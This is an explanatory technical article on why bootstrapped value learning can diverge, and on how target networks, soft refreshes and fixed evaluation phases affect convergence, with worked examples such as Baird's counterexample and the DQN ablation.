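# Target networks and fixed-policy evaluation phases in bootstrapped value learning

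## Why can a value function that learns from its own predictions fail to converge?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn to act from rewards. Many of them learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, and then prefer the actions with the highest estimates. To train this function efficiently, they use its own predictions as part of the training signal. This often works well, but on some problems, including ones small enough to work through by hand, it makes the estimates grow without limit. Designers of deep reinforcement learning agents have therefore added stabilising methods since the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2013. The most common is the target network, a delayed copy of the value function that supplies the predictions used in training. Another is to keep the agent's policy fixed for a while so that the value function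 can learn to estimate the rewards that policy earns.

### Values and the Bellman equations

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s' with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

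The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. If every reward is between −1 and 1, no true action value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 100 when γ = 0.99, so an estimate in the thousands must be wrong.

Action values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy it reads

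Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s', a') ], with a' drawn from π in state s'.

The values Q* of the best possible policy satisfy a similar equation, with a maximum in place of the policy's choice:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a' of Q*(s', a') ].

The right-hand side of either equation defines a Bellman operator, which turns any guess at the values into a new guess with a smaller maximum error. If we apply the fixed-policy operator to two guesses and subtract the results, the rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between the guesses at the next states. An average cannot exceed the largest difference, so the largest gap between the new guesses is at most γ times the largest gap between the old ones. The same bound holds for the operator with the maximum, because the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions. Applying either operator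 repeatedly therefore leads to the true values from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, the error halves at least once every 69 applications.

Policy evaluation finds Q^π for a given policy π. Policy improvement replaces π with a policy that prefers higher-valued actions. An agent can alternate between the two or blend them at every step.

### Learning from a guess

Applying the exact operator requires the environment's probabilities and a separate number for every state and action. A learning agent usually has only sampled transitions (s, a, r, s') and a function Q_θ with far fewer adjustable parameters θ than there are states. In linear function approximation, Q_θ(s, a) is a weighted sum of fixed features of s and a, and θ holds the weights. A neural network also learns its features, so its output is nonlinear in θ. In both cases, adjusting θ for one state also changes the values of others.

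Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with one sampled transition. It compares the current prediction with the bootstrapped target r + γQ_θ(s', a'), and moves θ to reduce the difference:

δ = r + γQ_θ(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a)

θ ← θ + α δ ∇Q_θ(s, a)

Here δ is the TD error, α is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Bootstrapping means using an existing estimate, Q_θ(s', a'), in place of the rewards that would follow. In policy evaluation, a' comes from the evaluated policy, whose value the agent is learning. Q-learning instead takes the action with the highest current estimate, so its target is r + γ max Q_θ(s', a') and its evaluated policy is always the greedy one.

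The target depends on θ, so a true gradient step on the squared error δ²/2 would be αδ(∇Q_θ(s, a) − γ∇Q_θ(s', a')). TD learning treats the target as a constant and drops the second term, which is why researchers call it a semi-gradient method. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps reduces a fixed loss on average, but a semi-gradient method has no such loss, so it has no general guarantee of convergence.

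Restoring the missing term makes learning converge again, but often to the wrong values. Suppose a start state leads half the time to a state X, which ends the episode with reward 1, and half the time to a state Y, which ends it with reward 0. With no discounting and a separate table entry for each state, TD learning finds the correct values, 1 for X and 0 for Y. Following the full gradient of the squared TD error instead gives 3/4 for X and 1/4 for Y, because two errors of 1/4 in each episode have a smaller sum of squares than a single error of 1/2.

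### How the choice of data can undo the contraction

The policy that collects the data, called the behaviour policy, can differ from the policy being evaluated. Data are on-policy when the two policies are the same and states appear in the data as often as that policy visits them. Otherwise the data are off-policy, as when an agent learns from stored experience or explores with actions that its final policy would not choose.

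A problem with one weight shows why this matters. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The value function assigns w to A and 2w to B, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.99 and w starting positive, an update at A has the TD error 2γw − w = 0.98w and raises w by 0.98αw. An update at B has the error 2γw − 2w = −0.02w. The gradient at B is 2, so that update lowers w by only 0.04αw, and it takes about 25 updates at B to cancel one at A.

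An agent that follows the policy passes through A once and then stays at B, so w shrinks to zero. If A instead makes up more than about 4% of the data, w grows without limit. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

The same thing happens if the Bellman operator is exact and only the function class is limited. The operator maps the values (w, 2w) to 2γw for both states, which reduces the largest value by the factor γ. But no weight gives A and B equal non-zero values, so the learner has to use the closest pair it can represent, a step called projection. A least-squares fit that counts A and B equally returns the weight 6γw/5, or about 1.19w, so the projection increases the error by more than the operator reduced it. A fit that counts only B returns γw, which is smaller than w, as it should be.

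Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that learning converges for linear functions when the data are on-policy. Their setting is a Markov chain, which is what a decision process becomes once the policy stops changing. They measure the size of a value function by its root mean square, weighting each state by how often the chain visits it in the long run. Replacing each state's value by the average value of its successors never increases this size, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and one more step of the chain doesn't change the long-run frequencies. The Bellman operator therefore also contracts by γ in this measure. Least-squares projection with the same weights never increases distances, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the two steps together still contract and have a single fixed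 point.

The average TD step therefore always points at least partly towards that fixed point. Linear TD learning converges with probability one if the features are linearly independent and the step sizes decrease suitably.

The fixed point is generally not the best available approximation. The 1997 theorem bounds its error at 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features permit, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. A footnote gives a tighter bound, due to V. Papavassiliou, which is 1/√(1 − γ²) for one-step TD learning, or about 7 at the same γ.

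When the data weight the states differently from the policy's long-run distribution, the operator contracts in one measure while the projection is guaranteed not to expand distances only in another, so their combination may not contract. In the conference paper *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that for any sampling distribution other than the long-run one, there is a Markov chain and a linear function class on which TD learning diverges. This is a worst-case result, and most mismatches on most problems do not cause divergence.

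*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for linear TD learning to be stable despite a mismatch. The condition is that, for every setting of the weights, γ times the root-mean-square value at the next states is smaller than the root-mean-square value at the states in the data. This is not a necessary condition, because in the example with A and B it fails once A makes up about 2.7% of the data, while w doesn't begin to grow until A reaches 4%.

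Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. For linear functions, removing any one of the three removes the danger of divergence. A table with one entry per state and action needs no projection. A target made of the full observed return does not depend on θ, so learning becomes ordinary regression. With on-policy data, the 1997 theorem applies. Each of the three is hard to give up, though, because large problems need function approximation, waiting for full returns slows learning, and an agent restricted to on-policy data cannot reuse old experience.

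With neural networks, even on-policy data do not guarantee convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a nonlinear function on which on-policy TD learning diverges, though they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether TD learning could also diverge with ordinary neural networks. Fellows and colleagues trace the instability to an extra term in the matrix that determines stability. This term multiplies the function's curvature in θ by the gap between its values and their Bellman targets. It is zero for linear functions, which have no curvature, but for a nonlinear function it can be large enough to outweigh the stabilising terms.

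### Baird's counterexample

The standard demonstration of the deadly triad is a problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, counted about 3,000 papers that mention it. The problem has two actions and seven states, six of which are called "upper" states. The solid action always leads to the seventh state, and the dashed action leads to one of the six upper states at random. The behaviour policy picks dashed with probability 6/7 and solid with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The evaluated policy always picks solid. Every reward is zero.

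The value function is linear with eight weights. Upper state i has the value 2w_i + w₈, and the seventh state has the value w₇ + 2w₈. All true values are zero, and the function represents them exactly when every weight is zero. Because the states' feature vectors are linearly independent, the function can represent any set of state values, so the problem seems very favourable to linear learning.

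TD learning diverges on it anyway, for any positive step size. The weights diverge even when every sweep applies the exact average update to all seven states, so random sampling is not the cause. The usual starting weights are 10 for w₇ and 1 for the rest, which gives each upper state a value of 3 and the seventh a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. Six of the seven updates in a sweep therefore increase the shared weight w₈, each with a TD error of 8.88, and only the seventh state's update decreases it, with an error of −0.12. All the targets are computed from the seventh state's value, in which w₈ counts double, so increasing w₈ also raises the targets.

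The upper states never catch up. As long as the first six weights start equal they stay equal, and the whole process reduces to two numbers: the value u of every upper state and the value v of the seventh. Write e = γv − u for the TD error at an upper state and f = −(1 − γ)v for the error at the seventh. One sweep with step size α then changes them as follows:

u ← u + (α/7)(10e + 2f)

v ← v + (α/7)(12e + 5f)

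Each unit of e raises v by more than it raises u, so updates meant to close the gap widen it. The matrix of this linear system has two positive eigenvalues, about 1.67 and 0.16, so the values grow at any step size. In the faster-growing direction, v settles at about 1.18 times u, which keeps the target γv above u. At α = 0.01, the values double roughly every 290 sweeps. With on-policy data, the agent would stay in the seventh state, only the error f would drive updates, and v would decay to zero.

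Fellows and colleagues ran ordinary TD learning on the problem with the same step size and discount factor, and the parameters diverged, consistent with the arithmetic. The parameters converged when the target's parameters stayed frozen for long enough. The TD update causes the divergence, since other algorithms converge on this problem. Yao studied one of them, TDC, which uses a second set of weights to follow the gradient of a proper loss. TDC is stable with well-chosen step sizes but very slow. Late in training, the error at the seventh state is multiplied by 0.99975 at each step, so halving it takes almost 2,800 steps.

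### What moves in a bootstrapped target

In Baird's problem the evaluated policy never changes, so the divergence comes entirely from value estimates feeding back into their own targets. When an agent is also improving its policy, learning can change the target r + γQ_θ(s', a') both through the estimate Q_θ and through the policy that picks a'.

Suppose a next state offers two actions with estimated values 5.0 and 4.9, and one round of learning changes the estimates to 4.8 and 5.1. Ignoring the discount factor γ, the Q-learning target rises by 0.1, from 5.0 to 5.1. This rise combines a 0.2 drop in the value of the action the old policy would have chosen with a 0.3 gain from switching to the other action. The 0.3 gain is the policy-change effect, which can be larger than the target's total movement, as it is here. In Q-learning, the same parameters θ determine both the value estimates and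 the policy. Agents with a separate policy network can update the two on different schedules and can hold either one fixed while the other changes.

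## What does a target network change in the regression?

The target network has its own parameters, θ⁻, and computes the bootstrapped targets while the online network, with parameters θ, learns from them. DQN, which applies Q-learning to a neural network, minimises the loss

L(θ) = ½ E[ ( r + γ max over a' of Q_θ⁻(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a) )² ],

where the average runs over stored transitions. If a transition ends the episode, its target is just r. Every K gradient steps the algorithm copies θ into θ⁻. This copy is a hard refresh, and K is the refresh period. Many papers call K the "target update frequency", although a larger K means rarer updates. The second network doubles the memory needed for parameters but adds almost no computing time, because the learner has to evaluate some network at s' anyway.

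### One refresh cycle

A cycle starts just after a refresh, when θ and θ⁻ are equal. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It acts, usually taking the action that the online network values most and occasionally a random one, and adds the transition to a replay buffer, a large store of past experience.
2. It draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and uses θ⁻ to compute a target, or label, for each.
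3. It takes one gradient step on θ that moves the predictions Q_θ(s, a) towards the labels.

After K gradient steps it copies θ into θ⁻, and every label changes at once.

Within a cycle, a transition has the same label each time the agent draws it, so the gradient steps perform ordinary least-squares regression from state and action to label. Transitions from the same state and action can still have different labels, because rewards and next states are random. A least-squares fit averages these labels, and their expected value is exactly the Bellman operator applied to Q_θ⁻ at that state and action. Each cycle is thus an attempt to apply the Bellman operator once, using samples in place of the environment's probabilities.

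The one-weight problem from the previous section, where A and B have the values w and 2w and both lead to B, shows the difference this makes. If A and B are equally common in the data and γ is again 0.99, both labels are 1.98w⁻, and the average gradient step is

w ← w + α(2.97w⁻ − 2.5w).

Suppose w and w⁻ both start at 1. If w⁻ stays at 1, w converges to 2.97/2.5, or about 1.19. If w⁻ is set to w at every step, each step multiplies w by 1 + 0.47α, so w grows without bound. With α = 0.1, w reaches 1.18 after ten steps in the first case and 1.58 in the second.

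With the labels frozen, the regression converges instead of w growing without bound. But the next refresh raises the labels from 1.98 to 2.33, and the following cycle pushes w higher again. Whether the whole sequence of regressions converges depends on the features and the data.

### From Q-learning to fitted iteration

When K = 1, θ⁻ equals θ every time the agent computes a label, so the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. A larger K gives the regression more time to finish. The effect is easiest to see with a table, where each state and action has its own entry. If Q⁻ is the frozen table and TQ⁻ is the Bellman operator applied to it, then after K updates to one entry its average value is

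(1 − α)^K Q⁻ + (1 − (1 − α)^K) TQ⁻.

With α = 0.1, one update covers 10% of the distance from the old value to the new one, ten cover 65% and fifty cover 99.5%. As K grows, the cycle approaches one full application of the Bellman operator.

With function approximation, the same limit gives the function class's best fit to the labels, and the method is called fitted iteration. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these methods as two nested loops. The outer loop applies the Bellman operator, and the inner loop approximates each application by gradient descent. Q-learning takes one inner step per application, and DQN takes a constant number K.

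Fitted iteration is older than DQN. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) gave the name fitted Q-iteration to a method that learns from a fixed batch of transitions. It starts from a value function that is zero everywhere, so the first regression predicts the immediate reward. Each later regression keeps the same inputs and recomputes only the labels, using the function from the previous round. Because every regression starts from scratch, the method can use decision trees, which have no parameters to carry over, and can change the model's complexity between rounds.

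DQN differs from this in two ways besides stopping each fit early. It starts each regression from the previous solution, and its replay buffer changes during the cycle as new transitions arrive. The target network therefore fixes the rule that assigns the labels but not the data set.

The fitted-iteration view also explains the main drawback of freezing the target network, which is that reward information spreads slowly. The Nth function in Ernst and colleagues' sequence approximates the best return obtainable over N steps, so each refresh extends the horizon by one step. With a tabular value function and one-step targets, a reward ten steps ahead of a state can't affect that state's label until ten refreshes have passed. At K = 8,000, a common setting for DQN, that takes 80,000 gradient steps.

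Ernst and colleagues bound the worst case when every regression is exact. After N rounds, the policy's return is at most 2γ^N B/(1 − γ)² below the best possible return, where B is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 and B = 1, returns can reach 100, and the bound takes 986 rounds to drop below 1.

### The stop-gradient is a separate device

The semi-gradient rule from the previous section, which programmers call a stop-gradient, is easy to confuse with a target network. A learner with K = 1 still uses a stop-gradient but effectively has no target network.

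Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, write the loss as a function of two arguments, H(θ⁻, θ). Every Q-learning step follows the gradient of H with respect to θ alone, even when K = 1 and θ⁻ and θ are equal.

In the one-weight problem, the usual update at state A raises w by 0.98αw, while differentiating the target as well would lower it by 0.96αw. The stop-gradient alone therefore reverses the direction of the update here, at every K. The refresh period controls only how old the parameters in the label are.

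When K is greater than 1, the loss H(θ⁻, θ) stays the same function of θ until the next refresh, and each update uses its true gradient, so the standard theory of gradient descent applies during that time. At K = 1 the loss changes after every step, so the theory never applies.

### How the target network entered deep Q-learning

In 2005, Martin Riedmiller published neural fitted Q-iteration, which used a neural network for the regression. He later co-wrote the first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the raw pixels of seven Atari 2600 games with a variant of Q-learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) credits the periodically copied target network to the version of DQN published in *Nature* that year. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, describes both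 the replay buffer and the target network as steps towards fitted Q-iteration, and adds that DQN still had no guarantee of stability.

The DQN team measured the contribution of each component in 2015 with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method. They trained agents on five games for 10 million frames, with and without replay and with and without a separate target network. For each combination they tried three learning rates, tested the agent every 250,000 frames and reported the highest average score. Silver, in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides by one of DQN's authors, lists the results, rounded here:

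| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

The target network raised the score in all ten comparisons. With replay on, the increase ranged from about 20% on Enduro to about 250% on Seaquest. Replay alone beat the target network alone on every game except Seaquest, and on Breakout it raised the score from 3 to 241.

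These numbers are good evidence that the target network helped this agent score higher, but much weaker evidence that it made training more stable. The table reports the highest score, so a collapse later in training would not show. It also gives no value estimates, so a low score might come from diverging values or from something else, such as slow learning. The agents without a target network clearly learned something, since one of them scored 831 on Enduro.

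The comparison probably also favours the full agent. The team chose that agent's settings by an informal search on five games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and varied only the learning rate for the ablation. An agent without a target network might have done better with settings tuned for it.

Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, also lists the scores of a linear value function, which reached 3 on Breakout, 62 on Enduro and 656 on Seaquest. The DQN team trained this linear learner with both replay and a target network, so the fair comparison is with the last column of the table, where the deep network scores far higher on all five games. Brunskill instead compares the linear scores with those of the plain deep network, and concludes that using a deep network alone sometimes hurts performance.

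### Soft refresh

DQN's labels stay constant for thousands of steps and then jump. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) replaced the jump with a gradual change. The paper introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an agent for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. DDPG has one network for the values and another for the policy, and it keeps a slow copy of each. After every gradient step, the copies move a small fraction τ of the way towards the originals:

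θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

This is a soft refresh, also known as Polyak averaging. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that θ⁻ is a weighted average of all past online parameters,

θ⁻ = τ[ θ_t + (1 − τ)θ_{t−1} + (1 − τ)²θ_{t−2} + … ],

where θ_t is the current online network and the weights shrink by a factor of 1 − τ for each step back in time.

To find the delay this causes, suppose the online parameters jump to a new value and stay there. After n steps, a fraction (1 − τ)^n of the gap between the copy and the online parameters remains. This fraction falls to 1/e, or about 37%, after roughly 1/τ steps (the time constant) and to one half after roughly 0.69/τ steps (the half-life). For τ = 0.005, the time constant is about 200 steps and the half-life is about 139. Less than 1% of the gap remains after 1,000 steps. This value of τ is still in use, for example in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for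 Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which uses it for DDPG on an underwater robot that follows pipelines.

Hard and soft refreshes can be compared by the average age of the parameters that produce the labels. Under a hard refresh, these parameters are between 0 and K − 1 steps old, or (K − 1)/2 on average. Under a soft refresh, their weighted average age is (1 − τ)/τ, which is 199 steps for τ = 0.005. A hard refresh has the same average age when K = 399. DQN's K = 8,000 corresponds to τ of about 0.00025, so its label parameters are much older on average than those under τ = 0.005.

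Equal average age doesn't make the two methods equivalent. Between hard refreshes the labels stay fixed, so the learner does true least-squares regression, whereas soft refreshes move the labels a little at every step. The soft target moves slowly enough to be nearly stationary, and the DDPG paper describes the result as closer to supervised learning. It also warns that the delay in passing on value estimates may slow learning. This delay disappears at τ = 1, as it does at K = 1, because the copy is always current.

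Averaging the parameters of a linear function also averages its values, but averaging the parameters of a neural network defines a new function whose values needn't equal the average of the earlier networks' values.

### What the optimiser carries across a refresh

Copying θ into θ⁻ replaces one regression problem with another, but most implementations keep the optimiser's state. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for each parameter: m, an average of recent gradients, which sets the direction of the step, and v, an average of their squares, which scales the step down where gradients have been large. With the default settings, the weight of a past gradient halves about every 7 steps in m and about every 690 in v.

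Asadi and colleagues measured how well the old averages suit the new regression. They trained Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, on 12 Atari games. They compared m with the current gradient using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity averaged 0.389 just before a refresh and −0.002 just after it, so the direction that Adam had accumulated no longer helped with the new regression.

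To fix this, they set both averages and Adam's step counter to zero at every refresh. This often improved the scores with K = 8,000, and it helped at every other K they tried except K = 1. At K = 1 the averages never contain more than one gradient, so each parameter moves by about the full learning rate whatever the size of its gradient, and learning gets worse.

Resetting v alone gave much of the benefit, while resetting m alone did not help. Old gradients affect v for much longer than they affect m, which explains this well. A stale m decays within a few dozen steps of an 8,000-step cycle, but a stale v distorts the step sizes for many hundreds of steps.

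Resets also changed how the score depended on K. Without them, Rainbow did about equally well at every refresh period, including K = 1, so freezing its targets brought no measurable gain. DQN, however, degraded badly when K was small. With resets, Rainbow did best at intermediate periods well below 8,000, presumably because a freshly reset optimiser finishes each regression sooner. A refresh period tuned with one optimiser may therefore not suit another.

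Part of the gain may be unrelated to refreshes. Asadi and colleagues also reset Adam at random, with probability 1/K after each step, and this helped, though less than resets timed to the refresh. Their largest test, on 55 games, compared resets at K = 1,000 with the standard agent at K = 8,000, so it changed both K and the use of resets. The comparisons at equal K on the 12 games are better evidence for the effect of resets alone.

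With soft refreshes, there is no obvious moment to reset the optimiser's averages. Asadi and colleagues reset them every 5,000 steps in soft actor-critic, a continuous-control agent that uses Polyak averaging, and found only a small benefit. This fits the regression view, because the loss changes slightly at each step and the averages never become stale all at once.

### The greedy action freezes too

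The DQN target uses θ⁻ both to choose the maximizing action at the next state and to evaluate it. Throughout the cycle, the agent therefore evaluates the policy that is greedy with respect to the frozen network, even if a different action now has the highest value under the online network.

In the previous section's example, a round of learning changed the values of two actions from 5.0 and 4.9 to 4.8 and 5.1. Ignoring the reward and the discount, the label computed with a frozen θ⁻ stays at 5.0 throughout the cycle and jumps to 5.1 when θ⁻ is refreshed. That single copy brings in both the 0.2 fall in the old action's value and the 0.3 gain from switching actions, so the label shows only their sum, an increase of 0.1.

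The agent keeps acting on the online network, so its behaviour policy and the data it collects can change during the cycle while the evaluated policy stays fixed. Other designs separate the evaluated policy from the values. DDPG uses a slowly updated copy of its policy, with its own parameters, and Double DQN chooses the next action with the online network but takes its value from θ⁻. In the original DQN, a longer K holds the values and the evaluated policy fixed together, so the 2015 ablation does not show how much each contributed to the gain in score.

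## When does freezing the target stop divergence for a fixed policy?

When the evaluated policy is fixed, the labels change only because the value estimates change. Each refresh cycle is then a regression on labels computed from the previous cycle's estimates, and freezing the target stops divergence if this sequence of regressions converges. In a problem with a single weight, a longer refresh period K can either stop divergence or cause it, depending on the setting.

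### The refresh multiplier

Suppose the data contain only one state, with feature 1, so its value is w. Its successor has feature x' and therefore the value x'w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is w = 0. If ρ stands for γx', the frozen label is ρw⁻ and every gradient step is

w ← w + α(ρw⁻ − w).

Each step multiplies the gap between w and its label by 1 − α. The cycle begins at w = w⁻, where the gap is (1 − ρ)w⁻, so after K steps

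w = m(K) w⁻, where m(K) = ρ + (1 − α)^K (1 − ρ).

The number m(K) is the refresh multiplier, the factor by which the error in the weight changes from one refresh to the next. Learning converges if m(K) lies strictly between −1 and 1. At K = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − α(1 − ρ), which is ordinary TD learning. For step sizes between 0 and 2 it approaches ρ as K grows, which is fitted iteration. Three choices of ρ and α behave very differently in between:

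| Setting | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 15 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1.8, α = 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| ρ = −0.9, α = 1.2 | −1.28 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| ρ = −1.5, α = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | −0.02 | −0.99 | −1.04 | −1.50 |

With ρ = 1.8, no refresh period prevents divergence. The states A and B of the first section have this ρ if γ is 0.9 and the data contain only A. The multiplier equals 1 + 0.8(1 − 0.9^K), which is above 1 for every K. Freezing slows the growth because the label that w moves toward changes only at each refresh. Per gradient step, w grows by a factor of 1.08 at K = 1 and about 1.006 at K = 100. After 1,000 steps, it is about 10³³ times its starting value with K = 1 and 357 times with K = 100. A short run with rare refreshes can therefore look fairly stable while it diverges.

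With ρ = −0.9 and α = 1.2, learning diverges at K = 1 because the step size is too large. Each step overshoots the label by a fifth of the gap between w and the label, and at K = 1 the label already has the opposite sign to w. A second step on the same label removes most of the overshoot, and learning converges. TD learning would also converge with a step size below about 1.05.

With ρ = −1.5 and α = 0.1, TD learning converges without a frozen target, but freezing the target for too long makes it diverge. A complete fit would move w to −1.5w⁻, which is past zero and farther from it than w started. Stopping early limits this overshoot. Five steps bring w almost exactly to zero, fifteen give a multiplier of −0.985, and sixteen give −1.037. A smaller step size allows a longer period but doesn't remove the limit, because convergence requires (1 − α)^K to stay above 0.2, or αK to stay below roughly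 1.6.

A soft refresh avoids this overshoot. With ρ = −1.5 and α = 0.1, the one-weight problem converges for every 0 < τ ≤ 1 because the label starts to reverse direction as soon as w does. With ρ = 1.8, it diverges for every τ.

TD learning with small steps needs ρ < 1 to converge, while fitted iteration needs ρ between −1 and 1. With one weight, a target network can stop divergence only if it is caused by too large a step size. Stopping divergence that occurs at every step size requires at least two weights.

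### The same calculation with many weights

With a feature vector φ(s, a) for each state and action, three averages over the data determine everything:

Σ_cov = E[φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ], Σ_cr = E[φ(s, a) φ(s', a')ᵀ], b = E[r φ(s, a)].

The action a' comes from the evaluated policy. TD learning stops moving, on average, when Aθ = b, where A = Σ_cov − γΣ_cr. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that TD learning, fitted evaluation and everything between them solve this same linear system by the same iteration,

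θ⁻ ← θ⁻ + M(b − Aθ⁻),

and differ only in the matrix M. Numerical analysts call such a matrix a preconditioner. It changes how an iteration approaches the solution but leaves the solution where it was.

| Method | Gradient steps per refresh | Preconditioner M |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 1 | αI |
| Partially fitted evaluation | K | α[I + (I − αΣ_cov) + … + (I − αΣ_cov)^(K−1)] |
| Fitted evaluation | until the fit is complete | Σ_cov⁻¹ |

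Along a direction in which Σ_cov has eigenvalue λ, the preconditioner M multiplies the remaining error by (1 − (1 − αλ)^K)/λ. With α = 0.1, TD learning multiplies the error by 0.1 both in a direction with λ = 1, which the data cover well, and in one with λ = 0.01, which they barely cover. At K = 100 the factors are 1.0 and 9.5, and with a complete fit they are 1 and 100. A long cycle therefore takes much larger steps in the poorly covered directions, which speeds up learning there if the steps point the right way and divergence if they don't.

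The refresh multiplier becomes the matrix H = I − MA. When Σ_cov is invertible, H has the same form as m(K):

H = R + (I − αΣ_cov)^K (I − R), where R = γΣ_cov⁻¹Σ_cr.

If A is invertible, learning converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of H have magnitude below 1. If A is not invertible, convergence requires that the system have a solution. H may then also have the eigenvalue 1, provided that repeated multiplication by H causes no growth along that direction.

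A target network affects whether and how fast learning converges. It does not change the solution when A is invertible, because every method solves Aθ = b. Any approximation error in the TD solution therefore remains, however long the cycle. If A is invertible and the features can represent the true values exactly, the TD solution is exact.

Linearly independent features don't guarantee an invertible A. *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Bellemare, 2020) claimed that such features make the TD solution unique whenever one exists, and Wu and colleagues correct the claim. In the one-weight problem at ρ = 1, for example, the single feature is linearly independent, yet with zero reward every w is a solution. Uniqueness also requires A to have the same rank as the feature matrix, a condition that Wu and colleagues call rank invariance. This condition fails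 only when R has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so most problems satisfy it.

### Which method's convergence implies which

The eigenvalue conditions don't, in general, support the usual account that a longer refresh period is a step from unstable TD learning towards stable fitted iteration. When A is invertible, TD learning converges for small enough step sizes if and only if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. Fitted evaluation converges if and only if every eigenvalue of R has absolute value below 1. These conditions concern different matrices, and Wu and colleagues prove to what extent one implies the other.

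If TD learning converges at some step size, partially fitted evaluation converges at every finite K if the step size is small enough for that K. The permitted step sizes can shrink towards zero as K grows, so we cannot conclude from this whether evaluation with a complete fit converges. In the one-weight problem with ρ = −1.5, the upper limit on the step size α is 0.80 at K = 1, 0.102 at K = 15 and 0.016 at K = 100.

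When A is invertible, fitted evaluation converges if and only if, for every step size below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ_cov, training converges at all sufficiently long refresh periods. Wu and colleagues also state a weaker version for independent features, in which convergence at all long periods for just one such step size implies that fitted evaluation converges. That version has a borderline exception at ρ = −1 and α below 1, where training converges for every finite K but fitted evaluation flips the sign of w forever.

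They give two small examples, each with three state–action pairs, two features and γ = 0.8, to show that either TD learning or fitted evaluation can converge when the other diverges. In one, the eigenvalues of A are about 0.094 and 0.010, so TD learning converges, but R has an eigenvalue of about −1.011, so fitted evaluation diverges by overshooting, as the one-weight problem does at ρ = −1.5. The divergence is mild. With α = 1, the error grows only if the refresh period exceeds about 1,260 steps, and even a complete fit increases it by only 1.1% per refresh.

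The opposite example justifies target networks. Its A has eigenvalues −0.0006 ± 0.025i, so TD learning spirals outwards at every step size, but the largest eigenvalue of R is 0.946. With α = 0.1, learning still diverges when the labels are frozen for K = 3 steps, but it converges at every K from 4 upwards.

For some families of features, the two methods either both converge or both diverge. Wu and colleagues prove this under rank invariance when A has no positive entries off its diagonal and neither Σ_cov⁻¹ nor Σ_cov⁻¹Σ_cr has a negative entry. Features that group states into clusters, with one shared value per cluster, meet these conditions. With these features, R is γ times a matrix of transition probabilities between clusters, so both methods converge on any data that reach every cluster. The one-weight problem also meets the conditions whenever ρ ≥ 0 and ρ ≠ 1.

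Wu and colleagues also warn about linearly dependent features, which are common in learned representations. If some combination of features is zero on all the data, Σ_cov has no inverse, and M grows in proportion to K along the corresponding direction. They infer, but do not prove, that a long refresh period will then most likely make learning more divergent, except in special cases such as a separate independent feature vector for every state and action. There is a reason to doubt this inference. Each gradient step adds a multiple of a feature vector from the data to θ, so θ never moves along a direction perpendicular to all of them, and the growing part of M has no effect on the updates.

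### Why the step size matters

Textbook convergence proofs use step sizes that shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Fellows and colleagues prove that a target network with a fixed K doesn't help with these step sizes. Whether learning converges depends only on whether TD learning is stable, for both linear and nonlinear functions.

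The reason lies in the refresh multiplier m(K). For small α, (1 − α)^K is close to 1 − αK, so m(K) is close to 1 − αK(1 − ρ), the result of one TD step of size αK. When the steps are tiny, the online network hardly moves within a cycle, so it matters little whether the labels stay frozen or follow it. In the second example of Wu and colleagues, convergence takes K = 4 at α = 0.1, about 20 at α = 0.01 and about 200 at α = 0.001. Any fixed K eventually becomes too small as the step size decays.

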